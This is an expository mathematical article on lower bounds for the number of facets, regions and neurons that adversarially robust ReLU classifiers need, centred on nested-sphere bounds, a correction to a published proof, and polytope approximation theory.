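# Lower bounds on the complexity of robust neural network classifiers

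## Robust classifiers, linear regions and facets

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a small number of classes. Neural networks are accurate classifiers on many tasks, but a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can often make a trained network give the wrong answer. A robust classifier still gives the right answer after any change up to a stated size. A lower bound on the complexity of robust classifiers is a theorem that any network that is robust on a given task has at least a certain number of parts. If robustness requires many more parts than accuracy does, a network may be large enough to be accurate but too small to be robust, which would explain at least some of the vulnerability. The theorems differ in which parts they count and on which inputs they require the classifier to be right, so two results that look contradictory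 may differ only in one of these respects.

### Adversarial examples and the gap between classes

An input has d coordinates (a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784), and the perturbation radius ε is the size of the largest change under consideration. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a surface in d-dimensional space. An ε-adversarial example is then a point within distance ε of one class that the classifier assigns to another. A classifier is ε-robust on a set of data if it correctly classifies every point within distance ε of that set.

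The lower bounds concern classifiers whose answer is both constant and correct near a point. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls such classifiers "astute" and uses "robust" for those whose answer is merely constant. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust in that sense.

Whether an ε-robust classifier can exist depends on the separation, the smallest distance between two points of different classes. Suppose the closest cat and dog pictures are a distance s apart. If ε is s/2 or more, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so no single answer there is right for both. If ε is below s/2, the classifier that gives every point the class of its nearest data point is robust, because a point within ε of a cat is more than s/2 from every dog and is therefore classified as a cat. Yang and colleagues prove this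 for any number of classes. They also measured the separation of four standard image collections, using the largest change to any one pixel value as the distance. The last column below gives the robustness ratio ρ, which is the usual ε divided by half the separation. A robust classifier can exist only when ρ is below 1.

| Data set | Usual ε | Separation within training set | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
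| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of images that were noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. The measurements also cover finite samples, so they cannot rule out closer pairs among images outside those samples. Still, they make it unlikely that overlapping classes prevent robustness on these data sets. The existence argument does not limit the size of the network that computes the nearest-class rule, and lower bounds address that gap.

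### The decision axis and the slack

The decision boundary of the nearest-class rule is the set of points whose nearest data points include members of two different classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this set the decision axis. If each class is a single point, the decision axis is the perpendicular bisector of the two points, and if the classes are concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2. The distance from the data to the decision axis is half the separation between the classes, and no other decision boundary is farther from the data.

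The axis depends on how distance is measured. For two concentric spheres and Euclidean distance, it is the sphere halfway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that if distance is instead the largest change in any one coordinate, the axis comes within a Euclidean distance of order 1/√d of the inner sphere. A boundary that is ideal against one kind of perturbation can therefore be weak against another. Distances from here on are Euclidean, except where another distance is stated for a measurement on images.

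A robust boundary need not coincide with the decision axis. Circles of radius 1 and 3 have separation 2, and at ε = 0.9 the boundary must avoid everything within 0.9 of either circle. That leaves the band between radius 1.9 and radius 2.1, so the boundary can stray from the axis by at most 0.1. This maximum distance is the slack τ. For concentric circles or spheres, τ equals half the separation minus ε. If the gap between two classes varies in width, this formula gives the room only at the narrowest point, and the boundary has more room where the gap is wider. A thin curved band has little space for flat pieces, so nested spheres force a robust boundary to have exponentially many of them.

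### A network with three hidden units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) network consists of units, or neurons, each of which outputs max(0, weighted sum of its inputs + bias), where the bias is a constant. A unit is active when its output is positive. For two classes, a final unit without the max combines the last outputs into a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero.

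Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden units

- h₁ = max(0, x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

with score h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2. Each unit switches on or off along a line: the vertical axis x₁ = 0, the horizontal axis x₂ = 0, and the slanting line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they cut the rest of the plane into six unbounded pieces, three that share a side with the triangle and three that touch it only at a corner. Of the eight conceivable patterns of active units, seven occur. The eighth, with every unit off, would need x₁ and x₂ to be at most zero and yet add up to at least 1.

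| Active units | Position of the cell | Score | Piece of the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | the triangle | −1 | none |
| 1, 2 | beyond the slanting side | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | from (2, 0) to (0, 2) |
| 2, 3 | beyond the vertical side | −x₁ − 1 | from (−1, 2) to (−1, 0) |
| 1, 3 | beyond the horizontal side | −x₂ − 1 | from (0, −1) to (2, −1) |
| 1 | beyond the corner (1, 0) | x₁ − 2 | from (2, −1) to (2, 0) |
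| 2 | beyond the corner (0, 1) | x₂ − 2 | from (0, 2) to (−1, 2) |
| 3 | beyond the corner (0, 0) | −x₁ − x₂ − 1 | from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) |

The six segments form a closed hexagon around the triangle. The score is negative inside the hexagon and positive outside. A network needs at least three hidden units to produce a bounded decision region in the plane because, according to *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024), decision regions are always unbounded when no layer has more units than there are inputs.

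The table also shows the general rule that once the pattern of active units is fixed, every max in the network is either its argument or zero, so the score is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the input. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation cell, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that such cells are convex at any depth. A non-constant affine function is zero on a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, and a hyperplane meets a convex cell in one connected flat piece or not at all. So each cell contributes at most one facet, a flat (d−1)-dimensional piece of the decision boundary. The exception is a cell where the score is zero everywhere, as it would be on the whole triangle if the final bias were −1 instead of −2. An arbitrarily small change to the weights removes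 such cases without changing how the network classifies the data.

A linear region is a maximal connected part of input space on which the network computes one affine function. In the example, the seven cells have seven different formulas, so cells and linear regions coincide. In other networks, neighbouring cells can share a formula and merge into one linear region, which may be non-convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small network with five full-dimensional activation cells but three linear regions in the sense used here. They also found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, for instance, define a linear region by its active units, which makes it a cell. The difference is harmless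 for most purposes, since Hanin and Rolnick show that for generic weights most cells lie in different linear regions. However, a lower bound on facets carries over directly to cells but only generically to linear regions.

### Four measures of complexity

The example has 6 facets, 7 linear regions, 3 hidden neurons and 13 parameters (six input weights, three output weights and four biases). These numbers are close together at this size, but they grow apart at larger sizes.

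Suppose a network has d inputs and d hidden units, unit i outputs max(0, xᵢ), and the score is the sum of the outputs minus 1. All 2^d on/off patterns occur, and each one except "all off" yields a facet, so there are 2^d − 1 facets. With d = 20, that is 1,048,575 facets from 20 neurons and 441 parameters. This construction is not unusual, since Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) prove in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* that, outside special parameter settings, the boundary of any network of this shape has exactly 2^d − 2^m facets, where m is an integer that depends on the parameters (here m = 0).

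Since w hidden units have at most 2^w activity patterns, a boundary with N facets needs at least log₂ N hidden units, but this count gives no stronger guarantee. A lower bound on the number of facets that is exponential in d may therefore imply only a linear lower bound on the number of neurons. The numbers of neurons and parameters differ much less, because two successive layers of w units have only w² connections between them.

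The number of facets can also differ greatly from the number of linear regions, since a network may have many regions that its decision boundary never enters. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted both during training and found them largely independent. In one of their examples, a two-class problem in the plane with 300 training points per class, ordinary training produced a boundary of 491 pieces. Adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst perturbations it can find around each training point, produced a more robust boundary of 254 pieces. This result is compatible with any lower bound below 254, so it doesn't show that robustness is simple. A lower bound concerns the fewest pieces that can do the task, and ordinary training can produce far more than that.

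### VC dimension and Lipschitz constant

Proofs that count parameters often use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that split the plane by a straight line have VC dimension 3. They can label three points that do not lie on a line in all eight ways, because a line can separate any one of the points from the other two. They cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If three of the points lie on a line, no other line separates the middle one from the outer two. For ReLU networks of a given layout, the number of parameters limits the VC dimension,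 so a task that requires many different labellings requires many parameters.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is 3 for the function 3x and √2 for the three-unit network, where it is the steepness of x₁ + x₂ − 2. If the score at a point is m in absolute value and the Lipschitz constant is L, the decision boundary is at least m/L away, so for a given score, a smaller constant guarantees a larger distance. At the origin the network's score is −1, so the guaranteed distance is 1/√2, about 0.71. The nearest boundary point, (−½, −½), is exactly that far away. A step of length 0.85 to (−0.6, −0.6) crosses the boundary and raises the score to 0.2. If the true class has not changed, that point is an adversarial example.

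The Lipschitz constant means little without the score, since multiplying all the output weights and the final bias by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Used together with the score, the constant is practical because computing exactly how often a network is robustly correct is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) therefore mostly use networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and count the inputs for which the score alone guarantees robustness.

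### Three demands on a classifier

The definition of ε-robustness left open which data it covers, and the lower bounds fill that gap in three ways.

The weakest requirement, called robust memorization, is that the classifier be correct on a ball of radius ε around each of the n training points. Bounds for robust memorization concern the number of parameters needed, in terms of n, d and ρ. The related "law of robustness" also concerns a finite training set, but there the score function must fit noisy labels while having a small Lipschitz constant.

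The robust test error measures robustness on unseen data, as the probability that a fresh data point has a misclassified point within distance ε. The corresponding bounds are on the number of parameters a classifier needs to keep this probability small, so that it is robust on all but a small fraction of the distribution.

The strictest robustness requirement is that the classifier be correct everywhere within ε of every point that could occur in either class. The geometric bounds on the number of facets, such as the one for nested spheres, apply to classifiers that meet this requirement.

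A case tested by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell shows most clearly how much the demands differ. The two classes are parallel square sheets, 20 units on a side and 2 apart, in a space of d dimensions. The 450 training points are placed so that every point on the sheets is within distance 1 of one of them. By the paper's volume bound, the balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most about 3.5/d of the region within distance 1 of the sheets, which is under 1% when d = 500. Correctness on all the balls therefore guarantees very little about the rest of the region. Networks trained adversarially on this data with ε = 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller radii, and these radii shrank as d grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same test. The 450 points therefore contained enough information to classify the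 test data correctly, but training on the balls alone did not ensure that a network would use it.

A classifier that is correct near every possible point is also correct near the training points and near almost all unseen ones, so any lower bound for robust memorization or for small robust test error applies to it. Lower bounds for such a classifier don't necessarily apply in the other two settings. It may need exponentially many facets even when far fewer suffice for a classifier that only has to be correct near n training points, or that may fail on one input in a thousand.

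## Why nested spheres force a robust boundary to have exponentially many facets

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove that the number of facets in a robust boundary between two concentric spheres grows exponentially with the dimension d. They introduce the result with two circles in the plane, where the facets are line segments and the minimum number is easy to work out.

### Two circles

The points of one class form a circle of radius r₁, and those of the other form a larger circle of radius r₂ around the same centre. A classifier that is ε-robust at every point of both circles assigns the inner class at distance r₁ + ε from the centre and the outer class at distance r₂ − ε. Its score therefore changes sign between these two distances on every ray from the centre, so the boundary must encircle the centre within that band. The network may also change its answer close to the centre or far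 outside the outer circle, where robustness is not required, but boundary pieces there only add to the number of facets.

A straight segment cannot follow a curved band for long. The segment that gets furthest round touches the inner edge of the band at its midpoint and has both ends on the outer edge. The centre, the midpoint and one end then form a right triangle. The side from the centre to the midpoint has length r₁ + ε and the hypotenuse has length r₂ − ε, so half of the segment takes up an angle of arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)) as seen from the centre. The whole segment takes up twice that angle, and N segments have to make up a full turn of 2π. Hence

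N ≥ π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)).

For the earlier example of circles with radius 1 and 3, the formula gives the following numbers.

| ε | Band | Value of the formula | Fewest segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 2.55 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 7.14 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 to 2.01 | 22.25 | 23 |

Regular polygons drawn around the inner edge of the band attain these numbers. At ε = 0.9, for example, a regular octagon whose sides touch the circle of radius 1.9 has its corners at distance 2.057 from the centre, inside the limit of 2.1. A regular heptagon drawn the same way has its corners at 2.109, just outside the limit.

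The formula is simpler in terms of the slack. If R = (r₁ + r₂)/2 is the radius of the decision axis and τ is the slack, the band runs from R − τ to R + τ. The arccosine then equals 2 arctan √(τ/R), and for a thin band N is close to (π/2)√(R/τ). Dividing a small slack by 100 multiplies the number of segments by about 10. As ε approaches half the separation, the number of segments grows without limit. Any given network has finitely many activation patterns and hence finitely many segments. Therefore, even if it separates the two circles perfectly, it is not robust at some ε below half the separation.

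The number of facets grows because straight pieces must approximate the ideal boundary, which is a circle. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make this point by adding a third coordinate, x₁² + x₂², to every input. The inner circle then sits at height r₁² and the outer circle at height r₂², so a single horizontal plane separates them however small the gap is. A plane at height R² corresponds to the decision axis in the original two-dimensional space. A classifier with access to squared distances therefore needs no extra complexity to be robust on this task, and the same is true in any dimension. The lower bound applies to classifiers with piecewise-flat boundaries, such as ReLU networks.

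### The bound in d dimensions

In d dimensions the two classes are concentric spheres of radius r₁ and r₂, and the band becomes a shell between the spheres of radius R − τ and R + τ. A robust network's boundary must again surround the centre inside this shell. For the number N of its facets, Theorem 7 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives the bound

N ≥ c(d) · (R/(4τ))^((d−1)/2), where c(d) = 2√π · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2).

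The gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, appears only in the constant c(d). This constant is the surface area of the unit sphere in d dimensions divided by the volume of the unit ball in d − 1 dimensions. (In the plane, this is the circumference 2π divided by the length 2 of the interval from −1 to 1, which gives π. In three dimensions, it is 4π divided by the area π of the unit disc, which gives 4.) Even at d = 500, the constant is only about 56. The exponential growth comes from the other factor, which each additional dimension multiplies by √(R/(4τ)). If the slack τ is R/16, each additional dimension doubles that factor.

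In the plane, the theorem's bound reduces to (π/2)√(R/τ), which is the thin-band estimate for circles. In three dimensions, it reduces to R/τ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the bound for the number of linear regions, but they count facets in their proof.

### The area proof

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's proof compares the total area of the boundary with the largest possible area of a single facet, where "area" means (d−1)-dimensional volume. A three-dimensional example with R = 2 and τ = 0.1, where the shell runs from radius 1.9 to 2.1, illustrates the steps.

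The proof first finds a lower bound on the boundary's total area. The boundary surrounds the ball of radius R − τ, so it encloses at least that ball's volume. By the isoperimetric inequality, a ball has the least surface area of all bodies with a given volume. The boundary's area is therefore at least that of the sphere of radius R − τ, however the facets fold within the shell. In the example, this bound is 4π × 1.9², or about 45.4.

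The next step limits the size of one facet. A facet is the part of a hyperplane inside a convex cell, so it is itself convex. Let p be the point of the facet nearest to the centre and y any other point of the facet. By convexity, the facet contains the whole segment from p to y. If the direction from p to y made an angle of less than 90° with the direction from p to the centre, a short step along the segment would lead to a point nearer to the centre than p, which is impossible. The angle at p is therefore at least 90°, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from p to y is at most the squared distance of y from the centre minus that of p. Since y is at most R + τ from the centre and p is at least R − τ from it, that difference is at most

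(R + τ)² − (R − τ)² = 4τR.

So the whole facet lies within distance √(4τR) of p, and its area is at most that of a (d−1)-dimensional ball of this radius. In the example, the radius is √0.8, about 0.89, and the area is at most 0.8π, about 2.51.

This step requires the facets to be convex. A hyperplane through the centre meets the shell in a flat ring, which is wider than √(4τR) would allow and in high dimensions has far more area. A convex facet cannot cover this ring, because it would also have to cover the hole in the middle, which lies inside the inner ball.

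Dividing the minimum total area by the maximum facet area gives a lower bound on the number of facets. In the example, 45.4/2.51 is 18.05, so the boundary has at least 19 facets. In d dimensions the division gives

N ≥ c(d) · ((R − τ)²/(4τR))^((d−1)/2).

### An error in the printed proof

Theorem 7 has R² where this formula has (R − τ)². The printed proof correctly states that the sphere of radius R − τ has the least area, but then uses the area of the sphere of radius R instead. In the three-dimensional example, this raises the bound from 18.05 to 20.

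Using the correct radius multiplies the printed bound by (1 − τ/R)^(d−1). If d is fixed and the slack τ shrinks to zero, this factor tends to 1 and the error does not matter. But if the slack is fixed and d grows, the factor shrinks exponentially. With τ = R/10, it is 0.81 in three dimensions but about 10⁻²³ in 500.

The correction also narrows the range of τ in which the bound grows exponentially with d, from τ below R/4 in the printed formula to τ below about 0.17R. The printed proof therefore does not establish the theorem, but the theorem is true, and a different proof recovers its exact formula.

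### The cap proof

The alternative is to work out how much of the view from the centre each facet can block. This proof and the numbers derived from it don't come from a published source, but spherical caps are a familiar tool for such problems. *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) uses them to explain how well polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons, can approximate curved bodies. *On the Distance of Polytopes with Few Vertices to the Euclidean Ball* (Tikhomirov, 2015) uses a bound on polytopes to derive a limit on how efficiently caps can cover a sphere.

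Take again a facet in the shell, its nearest point p to the centre and any other point y of the facet. The triangle formed by the centre, p and y has an angle of at least 90° at p. The cosine of its angle at the centre is therefore at least the distance of p divided by the distance of y, and so at least (R − τ)/(R + τ). Seen from the centre, the entire facet lies within an angle

θ = arccos((R − τ)/(R + τ))

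of the direction of p. The directions within angle θ of a given direction form a cap on the unit sphere. For circles the cap is an arc, and θ is the same angle that gave the minimum number of segments.

Every ray from the centre crosses the boundary in the shell, so every direction lies in at least one facet's cap. The N caps therefore cover the sphere, and N is at least the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap. In three dimensions, a cap of angle θ covers τ/(R + τ) of the sphere. With R = 2 and τ = 0.1 this is 1/21, so the boundary has at least 21 facets, two more than the minimum from the corrected area proof.

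For a formula in any dimension, slice the cap off the unit ball with a hyperplane. The flat side of the slice is a (d−1)-dimensional ball of radius sin θ, and the slice fits inside the half-ball of the same radius that stands on this flat side. When one convex body lies inside another, its surface area is no larger. The slice and the half-ball share their flat side, so the cap has at most the curved area of the half-ball. That is half the area of a sphere of radius sin θ, or ½(sin θ)^(d−1) of the unit sphere. Since sin²θ = 4τR/(R + τ)², covering the sphere requires

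N ≥ 2 · ((R + τ)²/(4τR))^((d−1)/2).

This expression grows exponentially with d whenever the slack τ satisfies 0 < τ < R, because (R + τ)² exceeds 4τR by (R − τ)².

Another estimate of the cap's area yields Theorem 7 itself. We enlarge the sphere to radius R and use stereographic projection from the point opposite the cap's centre onto the plane tangent to the sphere at the cap's centre. This projection does not shrink any area, and it takes the cap to a flat ball of radius 2R tan(θ/2), which equals √(4τR) because tan(θ/2) = √(τ/R). The cap's area is therefore at most that of the ball. Since N such caps cover the sphere, its area is at most N times the ball's area, which is the inequality in the printed proof. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula is thus correct for every slack, even though their argument for it is not.

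The area proof gives a weaker bound than the cap proof because it combines the smallest possible total area with the largest possible facet, and no boundary can have both. The total area is smallest when the boundary lies everywhere against the inner sphere. A facet is largest when it touches the inner sphere at one point and reaches the outer sphere at its edge. A boundary made of such facets has more area than the inner sphere. The outer parts of each facet also cover a smaller solid angle, seen from the centre, than the same area on the inner sphere would, because they are farther away and tilted to the line of sight. The cap proof accounts for both effects.

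The half-ball estimate is the stronger of the two cap estimates in high dimensions, unless the slack is extremely small. In low dimensions it can be weaker, and in the three-dimensional example it gives only 12 facets.

### Radii 1 and 1.3

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) also uses two concentric spheres, to study adversarial examples on data whose geometry is fully known. With radii r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 1.3, the decision axis has radius R = 1.15 and half the separation is 0.15. Plain separation (ε = 0) leaves a slack of 0.15, and the shell is the whole gap from radius 1 to 1.3. At ε = 0.1, the robustness ratio ρ is 0.67, the slack is 0.05, and the shell runs from radius 1.1 to 1.2.

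The cap angle is 39.7° for plain separation and 23.6° for ε = 0.1. In low dimensions, a few caps of these sizes cover the whole sphere. The table gives the smallest number of facets the cap proof allows, using exact cap areas for d = 2 and d = 3 and the half-ball estimate for the other dimensions.

| Dimension d | Plain separation (ε = 0) | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 113 | 7,690 |
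| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁹ |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁹⁷ | 10¹⁹⁹ |

Each additional dimension multiplies the half-ball estimate by 1/sin θ, which is 1.57 for plain separation and 2.50 for ε = 0.1. The gap between the two cases grows from 5 versus 8 segments in the plane to about 102 orders of magnitude at d = 500.

The other formulas give much weaker bounds at d = 500, especially for plain separation (ε = 0). The corrected area proof gives about 10⁴² facets for ε = 0 and 10¹⁸² for ε = 0.1, while Theorem 7 gives about 10⁷² and 10¹⁹¹. The gap narrows as the slack shrinks. At ε = 0.14, where the slack is 0.01, the corrected area proof gives about 10³⁶⁴ facets, and both Theorem 7 and the half-ball estimate give about 10³⁶⁶.

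### What robustness adds to exact separation

The column for ε = 0 in the table concerns networks with no robustness requirement at all, which only have to be right at every point of the two spheres. Such a network already needs exponentially many facets. This is true whatever the radii are, since for ε = 0 the half-ball estimate becomes

N ≥ 2 · (r₂²/(r₂² − r₁²))^((d−1)/2),

and the fraction in it is greater than 1 for any r₂ > r₁. Theorem 7 hides this fact when the gap is wide. For ε = 0 its formula grows exponentially with d only if r₂ is less than 5/3 of r₁, and the corrected area formula does so only if r₂ is less than √2 times r₁. For radii 1 and 3, either formula could suggest that exact separation is easy in high dimensions and that robustness alone makes it hard. In fact exact separation of these spheres at d = 500 takes at least 10¹³ facets. Robustness at ε = 0.5 takes at least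 about 10⁴⁹ and robustness at ε = 0.9 at least 10¹⁸⁵, where the circles in the plane needed only 3, 4 and 8 segments.

These numbers are all lower bounds, and a larger lower bound does not by itself prove that robustness requires more facets. Even without robustness, separating the spheres could take as many facets. To rule this out, we need a boundary that separates the spheres with fewer facets than robustness requires.

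Choosing hyperplanes at random gives such a boundary for radii 1 and 1.3 at d = 500, by another calculation that is not in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's paper. The hyperplanes tangent to the inner sphere at N random points enclose a polytope around it. This polytope stays within radius 1.3 exactly when caps of angle 39.7° around the N points cover all directions. A random cap contains a given direction with probability q equal to the cap's share of the sphere, so all N caps miss that direction with probability (1 − q)^N, which is less than e^(−Nq).

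There are infinitely many directions, but it is enough to cover a finite grid of them with caps slightly smaller than allowed. A grid of fewer than 10¹⁴⁹⁹ directions can include one within 0.002 radians of every direction, so if caps that are 0.002 radians narrower cover the grid, the full-size caps cover every direction. With N random points, the chance that some grid direction remains uncovered is less than 10¹⁴⁹⁹ · e^(−Nq), which falls below 1 once Nq reaches about 3,450. For the narrower caps, q is at least 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so this happens with about 10¹⁰³ random points, and some choice of that many points must therefore cover every direction.

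A boundary with about 10¹⁰³ flat pieces can therefore separate the two spheres exactly, but every boundary that is robust at ε = 0.1 has at least 10¹⁹⁹, about 10⁹⁶ times as many. A ReLU network can represent the separating polytope because it can compute the maximum of any finite number of affine functions. Its activation cells may, however, cut some of the flat pieces into smaller facets.

The same random construction works in any dimension and for any shell, and the number of pieces it uses exceeds the cap bound by a factor that is only polynomial in d. The minimum number of flat pieces therefore grows at the same exponential rate as the bound, by a factor of 1/sin θ per dimension. For these two spheres, requiring robustness at ε = 0.1 raises that factor from 1.57 to 2.50.

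Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude from Theorem 7 that robustness requires larger deep ReLU networks, and Khoury repeats the conclusion in *Geometric Sampling Theory, Triangulations, and Robust Machine Learning*. For nested spheres, this is right if size means the number of flat pieces in the boundary, though showing it requires the comparison with plain separation as well as a lower bound on robust boundaries. Counting activation patterns shows only that 10⁹⁷ facets need at least 324 hidden units and 10¹⁹⁹ facets at least 662, so it does not follow that the network needs exponentially many neurons.

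## How the facet count depends on curvature, dimension and permitted error

The bound of 10¹⁹⁹ facets for spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions assumes that the data are curved in every direction and that the classifier makes no mistakes. If either assumption fails, the bound can fall by a hundred orders of magnitude or more.

### Flat and partly curved data

If the two classes lie on parallel hyperplanes, their decision axis is the hyperplane midway between them, so one facet is enough for every ε below half the separation, in any dimension. One facet is also enough for the parallel square sheets on which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially. Those networks still had adversarial examples, and a shortage of facets cannot have been the reason.

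Curved data do not always need a curved boundary either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the decision axis of two side-by-side circles of equal radius is a straight line. If the radii differ, the axis is one branch of a hyperbola, but a straight line is still enough to separate the classes. All points within ε of a circle of radius r lie in the disc of radius r + ε around the same centre. If ε is less than half the gap between the circles, the two discs do not overlap, so some line separates them. The same argument works for spheres in any dimension. The boundary can leave the curved axis here because the gap between the classes widens away from its narrowest point. Between nested spheres the gap has the same width all the way round, so the boundary has to follow it.

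Nested cylinders lie between these extremes. One class consists of all points whose first k coordinates form a vector of length r₁, and the other of those for which this length is r₂. The remaining d − k coordinates can take any value. With k = 2 and d = 3, the classes are two pipes around a common axis, and with k = d they are the nested spheres.

This task needs exactly as many facets as nested spheres in k dimensions. A network can achieve this number by ignoring the free coordinates and using a boundary that works for the k-dimensional spheres. It cannot use fewer, because setting the free coordinates to zero turns any robust network for the cylinders into one for the k-dimensional spheres. This adds no facets, since each facet is convex and leaves at most one flat piece in the slice where those coordinates are zero. The exponent (d−1)/2 in the sphere bound therefore becomes (k−1)/2.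 With radii 1 and 1.3, ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the bound is 7,690 facets whether d is 10 or 500.

Slicing also gives the facet count in a case where the data fill very little of the space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane inside a space of up to about 500 dimensions and allowed perturbations in every direction. At ε = 0.9 the task needs eight facets in the plane and only eight in the larger space, since an octagon extended unchanged through the other coordinates is robust there too. Yet the networks they trained in the ordinary way on 1,000 points from each circle became steadily less robust as the dimension grew. The required number of facets did not change, so it cannot explain the decline.

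### The theory of polytope approximation

Geometers have long studied how many flat faces are needed to approximate a curved body. They usually measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of one body to the nearest point of the other. A polytope that separates nested spheres robustly must contain the ball of radius R − τ and stay within Hausdorff distance 2τ of it, so the slack τ determines the permitted error.

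In the 1970s, Dudley proved that every convex body of diameter Δ can be approximated within Hausdorff distance h by a polytope with at most order (Δ/h)^((d−1)/2) facets, where the constant depends on d. For the ball, no smaller power of 1/h is enough. Bronshtein and Ivanov proved the same upper bound for the number of vertices in the same decade. *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives a short, self-contained proof of Dudley's theorem.

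Hoehner attributes the exponent to the same two facts as in the area proof for nested spheres. The width of a flat piece grows only with the square root of the permitted error, and the pieces have to cover a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Halving a small permitted error doubles the number of pieces in three dimensions and multiplies it by about 10⁷⁵ in 500 dimensions.

Dudley's theorem also bounds the number of flat pieces needed for other data. Suppose that all points within ε of one class lie in a convex body of diameter Δ, and that all points within ε of the other class lie more than 2τ from that body. Then some robust boundary has at most order (Δ/τ)^((d−1)/2) flat pieces. Nested spheres need the same power of 1/τ, so they are the worst case of this kind, up to a factor that depends on d.

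Dudley's bound depends on a body's diameter, so it overestimates the number of facets that long or thin bodies need. *Optimal Volume-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (Arya and Mount, 2023) replaces this diameter with that of a ball of the same volume, provided the body is at least h wide in every direction. The earlier *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (Arya, da Fonseca and Mount, 2023) used a ball of the same surface area. In three dimensions, each bound is proportional to the diameter it uses. The diameters for two ellipsoids are as follows.

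| Lengths of the three axes | Own diameter | Ball of equal area | Ball of equal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1 (pencil) | 100 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| 100, 100, 1 (pancake) | 100 | 71 | 21.5 |

For smooth bodies, later work by Gruber, Böröczky, Ludwig and others found how the number of facets depends on curvature. The relevant quantity is the Gauss–Kronecker curvature κ, the product of the curvatures in the d − 1 principal directions of the surface. On a sphere of radius R it is 1/R^(d−1). Gruber's theorem applies when κ is positive everywhere. Solved for the number of facets at Hausdorff distance 2τ, the formula that Hoehner gives becomes, for small τ,

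N ≈ (ϑ/v) · (4τ)^(−(d−1)/2) · ∫ √κ,

where the integral runs over the surface of the body and v is the volume of the unit ball in d − 1 dimensions. The covering density ϑ is the smallest possible average number of balls over each point when equal balls cover (d−1)-dimensional space. It is 1 on a line and about 1.21 in a plane.

For a sphere, this expression is Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound multiplied by ϑ, which accounts for the unavoidable overlap between round caps covering the sphere. Their bound therefore becomes exact in the plane as the slack shrinks, but is about 17% too low in three dimensions.

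In the best polytopes, the density of facets is proportional to √κ, so facets are denser where the surface is more strongly curved. If the surface is flat in even one direction, κ is zero. Gruber's theorem does not cover such surfaces, but the formula agrees with the result for nested cylinders, where the coefficient of τ^(−(d−1)/2) is zero and the facet count grows as a lower power of 1/τ. Arya, da Fonseca and Mount give an example built around a ball of dimension d − 2, where the lower bound has the exponent (d−3)/2, the same as for nested cylinders with k = d − 2.

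### Allowing a small share of errors

The cap proof for nested spheres uses the absence of errors to establish two conditions. Every ray from the centre must cross the boundary inside the shell, and no facet in the shell may extend into the ball it surrounds. If only the first were relaxed, so that 2% of rays could violate it, the caps would still have to cover 98% of the sphere, and the bound would fall by only 2%. The second condition matters far more because it keeps the caps small. In the 500-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, it limits each facet to less than one part in 10¹⁹⁸ of all directions.

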